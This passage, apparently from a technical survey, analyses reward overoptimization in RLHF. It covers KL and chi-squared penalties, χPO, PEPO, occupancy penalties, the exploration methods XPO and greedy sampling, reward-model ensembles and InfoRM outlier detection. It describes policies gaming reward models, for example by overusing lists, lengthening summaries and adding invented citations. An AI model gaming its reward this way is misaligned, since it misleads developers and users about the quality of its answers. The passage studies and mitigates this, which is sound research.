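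A sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal much about one-in-a-million responses, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence received 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, and Llama's log-probability of writing it was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in reward. Keeping only the top one in 630,000 of Llama's own responses would result in the same divergence. The search didn't cover all possible sequences, but it found nothing like the enormous errors at small KL divergence that the theorem requires.

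One reason to doubt that catastrophic Goodhart is what limits RLHF today is that a model with a finite context can write only finitely many texts, so its reward has a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. How much this helps depends on the maximum. Suppose a one-in-a-million hack scores 10 standard deviations above average. To raise the average score by 1 standard deviation, the policy must produce the hack 10% of the time, which requires a KL divergence of 1.06 nats. Shifting normally distributed scores up by the same amount requires only 0.5 nats. If the hack scored 100 standard deviations above average, producing it 1% of the time would be enough, and the required divergence would drop to 0.08 nats. A bounded reward can therefore behave like a heavy-tailed one if its extremes are large enough compared with its ordinary spread.

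Developers can clip the scores, but this creates new errors when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore the large gains and losses that matter most.

Training may also never reach these policies. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only responses it samples, and a run that draws 100,000 responses will probably never sample a one-in-a-million hack unless training first makes it more common. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on training dynamics, and think KL and proxy reward are more likely to grow together than KL is to vanish. They are more worried about a fixed KL target like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. Once the policy has found a hack, it can gain more reward by making the hack more extreme than by improving its other answers, and it may give up quality to stay within the KL budget.

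The independence assumption probably fails in practice. This weakens the reassuring theorem more than the alarming result in Theorems 1 to 3, which don't need the assumption. Kwa and colleagues think the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed is most likely due to dependence between error and quality, although OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones. Either way, they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

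### A penalty on large probability ratios

The heavy-tail construction works because the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of a probability ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, proposed adding a penalty on the ratio itself. If a response becomes 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy, the KL penalty is 6.9β each time the policy produces it, and the new penalty is 1,000β. For a response that becomes twice as likely, the penalties are 0.69β and 2β, so the two differ mostly for extreme changes in probability.

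The average ratio over the policy's own responses is the coverage coefficient,

κ(π) = Σ π(y) × π(y)/π₀(y).

The coverage κ(π) equals 1 when the policies are identical, and κ − 1 is the usual chi-squared divergence (twice the version that Huang and colleagues use). Coverage limits how much less accurate a reward model can be on a new policy's responses. If the comparisons came from the reference's responses, and the reward model's root-mean-square error on those responses is ε, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average absolute error on the new policy's responses is at most ε√κ(π). No similar bound holds for KL. In the heavy-tail example, the policy at t = 1,000 is only 0.08 nats from the reference but has a κ of about 100. At t = 1,000,000 the KL is almost zero, yet κ is still about 100. The average error under the new policy can exceed the average under the reference by at most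 √(κ − 1) times the error's standard deviation under the reference, so a chi-squared limit also controls heavy-tailed errors with finite variance.

The three-response example also looks different when measured this way. The policy that always gives the good answer B and the tilted policy that gives the overrated answer C 23% of the time are both 1.2 nats from the reference. Their coverage coefficients are 3.3 and 53. The table compares the KL penalty with the combined penalty of Huang and colleagues, which gives equal weight to KL and their chi-squared divergence:

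| Penalty | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 1.7 (about the best) | 56% | 43% | 1.5% | 0.38 |
| KL, β = 0.5 | 3% | 9% | 88% | −2.56 |
| KL and chi-squared, β = 0.5 | 47% | 52% | 0.8% | 0.49 |
| KL and chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 0.3% | 96% | 4% | 0.83 |

With rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy under KL can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about exp(R/β). Under the combined penalty, the factor is at most about 1 + R/β. For R = 5 and β = 0.5, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. A factor of 11 is enough to favour B, which the reference already produces often, but not enough to make C dominant. The example suits the chi-squared penalty because the rare response is the bad one. If C were excellent, the penalty would limit its probability just as much, and learning to produce such responses would require gaining coverage through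 exploration.

Huang and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called χPO, which changes one line of DPO. It replaces log(π/π₀) in DPO's loss with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀) and clips the resulting reward differences. χPO still needs some KL penalty, however small its weight, because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero. The reward then can't be recovered from the policy, a step DPO relies on.

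### What the chi-squared penalty guarantees

The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π\*. Leaving out constants, the trained policy's true reward falls short of π\*'s by at most

ε√κ(π\*) + βκ(π\*) + ε²/β.

The first two terms grow if the data cover π\* poorly. The last term comes from overoptimization and doesn't depend on how far the trained policy moved. The reward model may overrate that policy by up to ε√κ(π), but the penalty subtracts an amount proportional to βκ(π), which grows faster. For a penalty of exactly βκ, the difference is at most ε²/(4β) for any κ. A KL penalty can't cancel the error in this way because KL may stay small while κ becomes very large.

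With the best β, the number of comparisons χPO needs to match π\* therefore depends on how well the data cover π\*, whereas for plain DPO it can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth ½, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, have probability 1/(2n) each. The fourth response takes the remaining probability and is worth 0. The data may well contain neither rare response, so the reward model may confuse them. If it guesses wrong and β is at most 1/(2 log n), DPO gives the worthless rare response at least as much probability as the safe one. χPO gives that rare response at most about 1/(βn), or 3% for 1,000 comparisons and β = 1/√1,000. Raising β protects DPO from this mistake but leaves more probability on the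 worthless fourth response.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The responses in the dataset must come from the reference policy, annotators must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the network must be able to represent the optimal policy. The constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Choosing the best β also requires κ(π\*), which nobody knows in practice, and the guarantee is weaker without it. For more general preferences, in which people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee.

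They tested χPO on TL;DR summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model and three runs per setting. GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting, β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise, but χPO tolerates bad settings much better. Part of this tolerance comes from stronger regularization, since the χPO policies also stayed closer to the reference in KL at the same β. The experiment gives a good reason to use χPO when nobody can tune β carefully, but little evidence that its best policy beats a well-tuned DPO policy.

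### When the reference did not write the data

Many developers train on responses that other models wrote. The UltraFeedback dataset, for example, includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. The distance from a developer's own reference is then a poor guide to which responses the data cover. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by training several policies on separate parts of the dataset, using a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. Its method, PEPO, gives each response the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, after correcting for differences in scale, and then renormalises. If one policy gives a response 20% and another gives it 0.1%, the response stays rare. The policies should agree on responses that the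 data clearly support, and are more likely to differ where they had to extrapolate.

There are too many possible responses to sum these minimum probabilities over all of them. PEPO can instead sample a response from one of the policies and accept it with a probability equal to its minimum probability across the policies divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. This takes many attempts when the policies assign different probabilities to the same responses, so most of the experiments used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token.

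Barla and colleagues proved that the amount of data needed to match a policy depends on how well the dataset covers that policy, even if the data's source is unknown. The proof treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a table, and the bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses. The theorem supports the principle that coverage matters, but language has so many possible responses that the bound can't be used to decide how much data to collect.

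The experiments are more encouraging. On UltraFeedback, PEPO's best win rate against the initial model was 76.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with an added supervised loss. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Ensembles of two or three policies were enough to stop the decline seen with DPO. With the 7-billion-parameter models, larger ensembles did worse because each policy had less data. The policies have to run together, so developers don't get a single model they can train further.

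### Limiting visited states instead of actions

All these penalties compare the probabilities of complete responses. When a policy acts over many steps, a limit on how much its choice changes at each step can still allow a large change in the states it reaches. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. At each step, the trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but these differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the occupancy measure, which is the discounted distribution of the states and actions that a policy visits.

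Their theory starts from a simple description of a useful proxy: over the states and actions that the base policy visits, it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The proxy consists of r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated part with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and Cauchy–Schwarz limits how much a change of policy can raise that part. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5. At χ² = 4 the bound is −0.25, so the policy may have become worse. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a general guarantee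 of this kind.

In the glucose simulation, the base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands), and training on the proxy with no penalty lowered it to −599. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the base policy. A chi-squared penalty on occupancy, the distribution of states and actions the policy visits, gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. A KL penalty on occupancy gave −48.9, so most of the improvement came from limiting states rather than from the choice of divergence. Penalising occupancy also beat penalising actions in simulations of traffic and a pandemic, and in a small grid world. It requires training another network to estimate occupancy ratios, and that network can make errors.

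For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the whole response counts as one action, so limits on actions and limits on states coincide. Laidlaw and colleagues could therefore compare only the divergences in that setting. Chi-squared reached 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL and 16.37 for the base policy. The difference between chi-squared and KL is small, given that the standard deviation over the KL runs was 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between actions and states to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. However, Kwa and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to a KL penalty on occupancy measures, so moving from actions to states doesn't solve the heavy-tail problem.

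Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, get a tighter bound from the same assumption by working out the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. Their penalty excludes the part of the shift that the proxy gain itself accounts for:

gain in true reward ≥ r × (gain in proxy reward) − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − (gain in proxy reward)²).

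In the example with r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.5 to 0.8. Training against this worst case gave better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues in all five environments tested. The bound covers only states that the base policy sometimes visits, because the true reward in other states could be arbitrarily low without affecting the correlation.

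Planning for the worst case can also sacrifice too much reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports tests on a language model in which a policy trained against the worst plausible reward reached a peak gold reward of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO and 1.27 for GRPO. A less pessimistic version reached 1.43 without an explicit KL penalty. It minimises regret, the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same plausible reward function, so it doesn't give up good responses merely because one such function scores everything poorly.

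## Exploration under a KL limit

Methods that avoid poorly covered responses also miss the good ones among them. A KL limit makes these good responses hard to find because the optimal policy only reweights responses the reference policy can already produce, and because training uses only sampled responses, which may never include a rare one.

Suppose the reference policy gives a better response a probability of e^−20, about two in a billion, and gives nearly all the rest to a common response whose reward is 1 lower. Under the optimal policy, the odds of the better response against the common one are e^(1/β − 20). At β = 0.1, the policy produces the better response about once in 22,000 samples. The two are equally likely at β = 0.05, and at β = 0.04 the better one has 99% of the probability. But lowering β doesn't help training discover that the better response earns more. Training must first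 see that response, which takes about 500 million samples from the reference on average.

For long answers, e^−20 is best read as the total probability of all responses that share the better idea, since any single wording is usually much less likely. The search is also shorter if parts of the answer are rewarded separately, because training can then reinforce them one at a time.

### Why online DPO can fail to explore

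Direct preference optimization (DPO) treats β log [π(y)/π₀(y)] as the reward of response y and normally trains the policy on a fixed dataset. Online DPO samples two responses from the current policy, obtains a preference between them, adds the pair to the dataset and refits the policy.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration, because new kinds of response turn up only by chance. They proved that for any β below about 0.087, there is a problem with two possible responses on which online DPO can fail for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. Failure here means that every policy in those rounds is at least 1/8 below the optimum, and the probability of this doesn't shrink as β falls. The reference policy produces the better response so rarely that both samples are usually the worse one, and comparing two copies of the same response gives no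 information about which response is better. The bound is about six rounds at β = 0.05, but 134,000 at 0.01 and 36 billion at 0.005.

### How XPO explores

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) changes how online DPO samples its pairs and adds one term to the loss. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference, for the same prompt.
2. Obtain a preference between them and add the pair to the dataset.
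3. Refit the policy to all the pairs so far by minimising

Σ (DPO loss) + α Σ log π(ỹ),

where the ỹ are the responses that came from the reference, and α sets the strength of the added term.

The new term lowers the loss when the policy gives less probability to the reference's own responses. This implements optimism in the face of uncertainty, the standard principle of acting on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the data. Acting on that hypothesis either earns the policy a high reward or produces evidence that the hypothesis is wrong.

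The formula for the optimal policy shows why the term is optimistic. Taking logarithms of π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z and rearranging gives

β log π\*(y) = β log π₀(y) + r(y) − β log Z.

The last quantity, β log Z, is the highest value of the penalised objective that any policy can reach. Because the reference's probabilities are fixed, a policy that makes the reference's responses unlikely implies that β log Z is high compared with their rewards. That would mean much better responses exist elsewhere. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, the added term favours the one that implies the most room for improvement over the reference's responses.

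In the example with the rare response, suppose every pair so far contains two copies of the common one. The DPO loss is then the same for every policy, so the optimism term determines the policy for any positive α. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the most optimistic hypothesis is that the unseen response's reward is 1 higher than the common one's. At β = 0.05, XPO therefore produces the unseen response half the time in the next round, without waiting for 500 million samples. Its probability stays high if labelers prefer it, but if they keep rejecting it, the DPO loss outweighs the optimism term and the probability drops again.

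One response in each pair comes from the reference policy because sampling both from the current policy can prevent exploration at small β, even when the reference policy has good coverage. Xie and colleagues show that that response could instead come from any other fixed policy.

### What XPO guarantees

Real prompts have far more than two possible responses, and how much exploration is needed depends on how many unfamiliar ones might be worth trying. Xie and colleagues measure this with coverability, which is defined using the single distribution of responses that best covers every policy the model can represent. Coverability is the largest factor by which any of those policies' probability for a response exceeds this distribution's. In the two-response example, an even split covers every policy to within a factor of 2, whereas the optimal policy at β = 0.05 makes the rare response 243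 million times as likely as the reference does. Coverability rises to about a million if any of a million unrelated responses could be the best and the model can represent a policy devoted to each.

Up to constants and most logarithmic factors, XPO needs C log|Π| / ε² rounds to come within ε of the optimum, where C is the coverability and |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent. The number of rounds has no factor of exp(1/β), but it grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, as in earlier guarantees based on the Bradley–Terry model. The reference policy doesn't need to cover the optimal policy.

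The theorem assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy and that the optimiser minimises the loss exactly in every round. The optimism term makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the loss to become harder to minimise as β falls, which is when exploration matters most.

The XPO experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three rounds of training, each with a large batch of pairs. The table compares XPO with the same procedure without the optimism term, and with an earlier model whose developers generated eight responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure win rates in chat, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

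| Model | Responses per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO | 2 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO | 2 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| Iterative DPO, best and worst of 8 | 8 | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO beat iterative DPO by about 2 points on both chat benchmarks, but Xie and colleagues say separate runs can differ by 3 to 4 points. After the first round, XPO was slightly behind on both. The theory is about finding responses that the starting model almost never writes, and the benchmarks don't show whether XPO found any.

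### How the KL term speeds up learning

Other theorists have found that the KL term can reduce the number of samples needed for learning. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed RLHF with a KL penalty toward a reference policy, treating each full response as a single choice. Early guarantees for this problem required about 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the optimum, no better than without a KL term. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, showed that about 1/ε samples are enough when ε is small and the reference policy has good coverage.

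The saving comes from making the policy less sensitive to errors in the estimated reward. Without a KL term, the best policy always picks the top response, so a tiny error can switch the policy entirely to a slightly worse response. The loss is then proportional to the error, which shrinks like 1/√n with n samples. With a KL term, a small error moves the probabilities only slightly from their best values, and the objective is almost flat near the optimum, so the loss is at most 1/β times an average of the squared error, which shrinks like 1/n.

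For example, suppose the reference produces two equally good responses, each half the time. At β = 0.1, overrating one by 0.01 lowers the KL-regularized objective by 0.000125, and overrating it by 0.02 lowers the objective four times as much.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that on some problems every algorithm needs at least roughly the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε² samples. For ε = 0.001, this minimum is 10,000 at β = 0.1 and 100,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001 it is a million, the same as with no KL term, so the saving disappears as β gets small.

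The algorithm first fits a reward function to feedback on the reference policy's responses. It then samples new responses from the optimal policy for that reward function and refits using both sets of data. The first stage needs about D²/β² samples, where D² is the largest squared disagreement between two candidate reward functions on any response, divided by their average squared disagreement on the reference policy's responses. The second stage needs about 1/(βε) samples regardless of D, so the number of extra samples needed because of poor coverage does not grow as ε shrinks.

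D² can be small even if some good responses are rare. If the reward depends on a few features that vary among the reference's ordinary responses, we can learn from those responses how good the rare ones are. If the ordinary responses give no information about the rare response in the example, D² is about e^20, and the first stage has to continue until the reference produces that response.

A later paper, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), removed the coverage assumption by using optimism. Its algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of any response to which the candidate reward functions still assign different values. Regret, the total shortfall from the optimum over T rounds, then grows with log T instead of √T. Between 10,000 and a million rounds, √T grows tenfold while log T grows by half. The analysis covers numerical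 rewards, not comparisons, and the bound depends on how often the rewards of new responses can differ from what the learner predicted from earlier data.

### Whether greedy methods are enough

Bonuses like this are hard to compute for a large model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret can grow as slowly as log T without them. Its algorithm fits the most likely reward function and computes the optimal penalised policy for it. Like XPO, it then compares one response from that policy with one from the reference policy. The algorithm is called greedy because it uses the estimated reward without a bonus, but its policy is still random.

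The proof uses a limit that the penalty places on optimal policies. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, any policy that could be optimal gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. Samples from the reference therefore provide some evidence about everything an optimal policy might do. This argument puts a factor of e^(1/β) in the regret bound. The factor is 2.7 at β = 1, the value in Wu and colleagues' simulation, where greedy sampling did almost as well as optimism. It rises to 22,000 at β = 0.1 and, at β = 0.05, to 485 million, the same as the average wait for the rare response.

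The results for greedy methods and for XPO are therefore compatible. Both the failure that Xie and colleagues proved for passive exploration and the greedy regret bound grow exponentially with 1/β. Wu and colleagues keep β fixed and study how regret grows with T, so they can treat e^(1/β) as a constant, and the reference always covers the optimum to within a fixed factor. Xie and colleagues care about small β, where that factor is so large that the greedy guarantee is useless.

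The table compares the bounds, leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on the reward range. Here d measures how often the learner's predictions can be wrong on new responses.

| Method | Samples to come within ε of the optimum | Where coverage enters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage sampling | D²/β² + 1/(βε) | The reference must reveal differences in reward |
| Optimism with numerical rewards | d/(βε) | Through d |
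| XPO | C/ε² | Through coverability, C |
| Greedy sampling | e^(1/β) d/ε | Through e^(1/β) |

In all four rows, the optimum is the policy that maximises the penalised objective, not the one that always gives the best response. At β = 0.1, a policy with zero regret under that objective still writes the better response in the example only once in 22,000 samples. Xie and colleagues point out that XPO's bound has no e^(1/β) factor, so β can shrink as the data grow, and the result then becomes a guarantee about reward alone.

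*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether learning finds the best response. It scores only the response that the fitted reward function ranks highest and ignores the probabilities of the others. If the best response always has a higher reward than the next best, by some minimum margin, a sufficiently accurate reward function ranks it first and the loss is exactly zero. Kang proved that with such a margin, total regret in online learning stays below a fixed limit, however long training continues. In offline learning, about log(1/ε) comparisons are enough to reach a loss of ε.

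"Best" here means the best response that the reference can produce, and the constants again depend on how often it produces each response. With pairwise comparisons, the online limit includes a factor of at least e^(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward. Kang's simulation had six possible responses, all equally likely under the reference, and the fitted reward usually identified the best one within 100 rounds. This result supports the claim that ranking responses is easier than learning every probability, but the simulation doesn't test the search for a rare response, which a language model would have to generate before anything could rank it.

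### Relaxing the penalty token by token

A penalty can also allow more exploration at some tokens than at others. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) multiplies each token's penalty by the old model's certainty at that point, raised to a power k. Certainty is 1 when the old model gives all its probability to one token and 0 when it spreads probability evenly over the vocabulary. With a certainty of 0.87 and k = 10, the penalty falls to about a quarter of its original size.

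In one experiment, researchers trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Most failures came from a few critical tokens, where the model tended to treat the number as if it were shorter. An error at one of these tokens always led to a wrong answer, and the old model was noticeably less certain at them than at others. With the ordinary KL penalty, the policy's probability of getting these tokens right often fell back to its starting level, but with the weighted penalty it rose and stayed high, and accuracy was much better.

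The weighted penalty works when the old model is uncertain where it needs to change. A probability of e^−20 could come from 20 tokens with a probability of 37% each, in which case the weighting would help. If it came from a single token that the old model was almost sure was wrong, the penalty would stay at nearly full strength. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address overconfidence.

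Entropy bonuses encourage exploration everywhere. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, derive the optimal policy when such a bonus accompanies a KL penalty. If the bonus has weight h, the optimum is proportional to

π₀(y)^(β/(β + h)) × exp(r(y)/(β + h)).

Raising the reference's probabilities to a power below 1 boosts rare responses by the largest factor, including bad ones. Suppose the example also has a million bad responses, each as rare as the better one and with a reward 0.5 lower than the common one's. With β = h = 0.1, the bonus raises the better response's probability from 0.005% to 0.14%, but it raises the bad responses' total probability from 0.001% to 79%.

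Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, describe the same problem at the level of tokens. When the vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, an entropy bonus moves some probability to tokens that make no sense in context. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of derailing the answer, 37% of 1,000-token answers avoid this, but only 0.03% of 8,192-token answers do. Their method, trust region entropy (TRE), applies the bonus only within a small set of plausible tokens. One version uses the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the current policy's probability. The "trust region" here is a set of tokens, not a limit on the size of an update. The runs had no reference penalty.

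| Task and model size | PPO | PPO with ordinary entropy bonus | PPO with TRE (99% version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1.5 billion | 57.0% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| MATH, 7 billion | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 64.1% | 63.2% | 67.0% |
| Countdown, 7 billion | 72.4% | 72.6% | 75.3% |
| Chat reward, 1.5 billion | 3.24 | 3.19 | 3.88 |
| Chat reward, 7 billion | 2.88 | 2.87 | 3.03 |

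MATH contains competition problems, and in Countdown, the task is to write an equation that reaches a target from given numbers. A rule checks the answers on both, so the gains there are real, if modest. TRE keeps the policy from settling too early on one of several plausible continuations, but it doesn't encourage tokens to which the current policy assigns low probability.

### Fresh labels and frozen reward models

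The chat results in the last two rows are harder to interpret, because a learned reward model both trained the policy and graded it. Huang and colleagues treat its score as the true objective and leave reward hacking outside their study. They report that the smaller reward model's scores lie between −3.5 and 4.0, so an average of 3.88 is close to the top of its range. Better exploration may have found better answers, or answers that the reward model overrates, and we can't tell which from these scores.

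The case for optimism assumes that someone judges the responses that exploration finds. In XPO's theory, every unfamiliar response receives a new label that reflects the true reward, which soon corrects any overestimate. Online label collection similarly corrected the GPT-2 summarisers of 2019. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, however, the labels came from a fixed preference model, so they could correct XPO's errors about that model's preferences but not the model's errors about human preferences.

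A frozen reward model's scores are least reliable on novel responses. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend estimating reward conservatively under uncertainty when the dataset is fixed, but deliberately exploring uncertain responses when people can label new ones.

There is only about a 0.04% chance that 100,000 comparisons of the reference's responses include the better response in the example even once, so a reward model trained on them is almost certainly extrapolating when it scores that response. Lowering β to 0.05 would make the better response as likely as the common one, but it would do the same for any equally rare response that the reward model wrongly scores 1 point above the common one.

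## Detecting responses the reward model cannot judge

The reward score for a given response needs to be reliable, but KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved. A detector is meant to estimate the score's reliability directly.

A policy's KL divergence from the reference can be a poor guide to whether the reward model can judge its answers. Suppose the comparisons include thousands of step-by-step solutions from another model, but the reference writes that way only 1% of the time. A policy that writes such solutions 90% of the time must be at least 3.8 nats from the reference, even though the reward model was trained on plenty of them. Suppose instead that the reference puts invented citations in 30% of its answers, and that labelers liked the citations without checking them. A policy can raise that share to 90% while moving as little as 0.8 nats from the reference, although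 the reward model's scores for these answers are wrong.

### Disagreement between reward models

Reward models, like the policies in PEPO, are most likely to disagree where they have to extrapolate. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the layer that produces the score. They then rewarded the policy with the average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus λ times the variance.

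Suppose all five reward models in an ensemble give an ordinary response a score of 1.5. Four of them give a strange response 1, and the fifth gives it 6. The strange response has the higher average score, 2 to 1.5, but the lower minimum score, 1 to 1.5. Subtracting λ times the variance from the average also ranks it lower. With λ = 0.5, its variance of 4 reduces its score from 2 to 0, while the ordinary response stays at 1.5.

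Coste and colleagues tested this with a gold model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, they found no overoptimization with the lowest score or the variance penalty, but they did find it with the average when labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

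Under PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a reference penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. With the ensemble, a much looser KL limit was therefore enough.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed within each size, and fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

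A reward model's zero is arbitrary, so the lowest of five scores may simply come from the model with the lowest zero. To prevent this, they first added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. TL;DR summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the supervised model's 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The rate rose to 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for those whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with separate pretraining also gave more reward at a given KL, and Eisenstein and colleagues regard ensembles and KL penalties as complementary.

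Some reward hacks received high rewards from every model in the ensemble. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but training against the ensemble led the policy to use lists in roughly 50% of its answers. If the reference policy also wrote lists 8% of the time, this change could add as little as 0.6 nats of KL divergence, so a KL limit might not have prevented it either. TL;DR summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the post. Policies trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers.

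Averaging k reward models reduces the standard deviation of independent errors by a factor of √k, or 2.2 for five models, but leaves a shared error unchanged. A shared error also adds nothing to the variance between models, so the disagreement penalty does not account for it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is optimal for the models' average reward, including any bias they share.

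### InfoRM's compressed representation

A single reward model can also provide a warning through its internal representation of a response. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, build on this with a reward model called InfoRM. Its first part, the encoder, turns a response into a code s of typically 64 to 256 numbers, and a small network g computes the reward from that code. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number, and the code is a random draw from those normal distributions. Training maximises

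log σ(g(s⁺) − g(s⁻)) − b [KL(p(s|y⁺) ‖ N) + KL(p(s|y⁻) ‖ N)],

where p(s|y) is the distribution of codes for response y, N is a standard normal distribution, and b is 0.1 in the best-performing version. The KL terms here compare distributions of codes, not policies.

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective, and the second penalizes information. If one of the numbers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every response, it carries no information and its penalty is zero. A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2.3 nats. Multiplied by b = 0.1, this is 0.23, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the first term by at least that much. This design, called an information bottleneck, should discard features of a response that don't help predict preferences.

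Miao and colleagues then measure how unusual a code is compared with those of the supervised model's responses. If those codes have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis distance of a new code is

D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)].

Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction. If one number usually varies by 1 and another, independent of it, by 0.1, a shift of 1 in the first is a distance of 1, while the same shift in the second is a distance of 10. Euclidean distance treats both shifts alike, and in tests on Llama 2 it separated hacked responses from normal ones much less clearly.

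If the supervised model's codes follow a normal distribution with k dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. A response's p-value is then the probability that a supervised response would be at least as far from the mean. With 64 dimensions, a typical supervised response is at a distance of about 8, and the p-value falls below 0.01 at about 9.7. The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the proportion of the policy's responses with p-values below 0.01.

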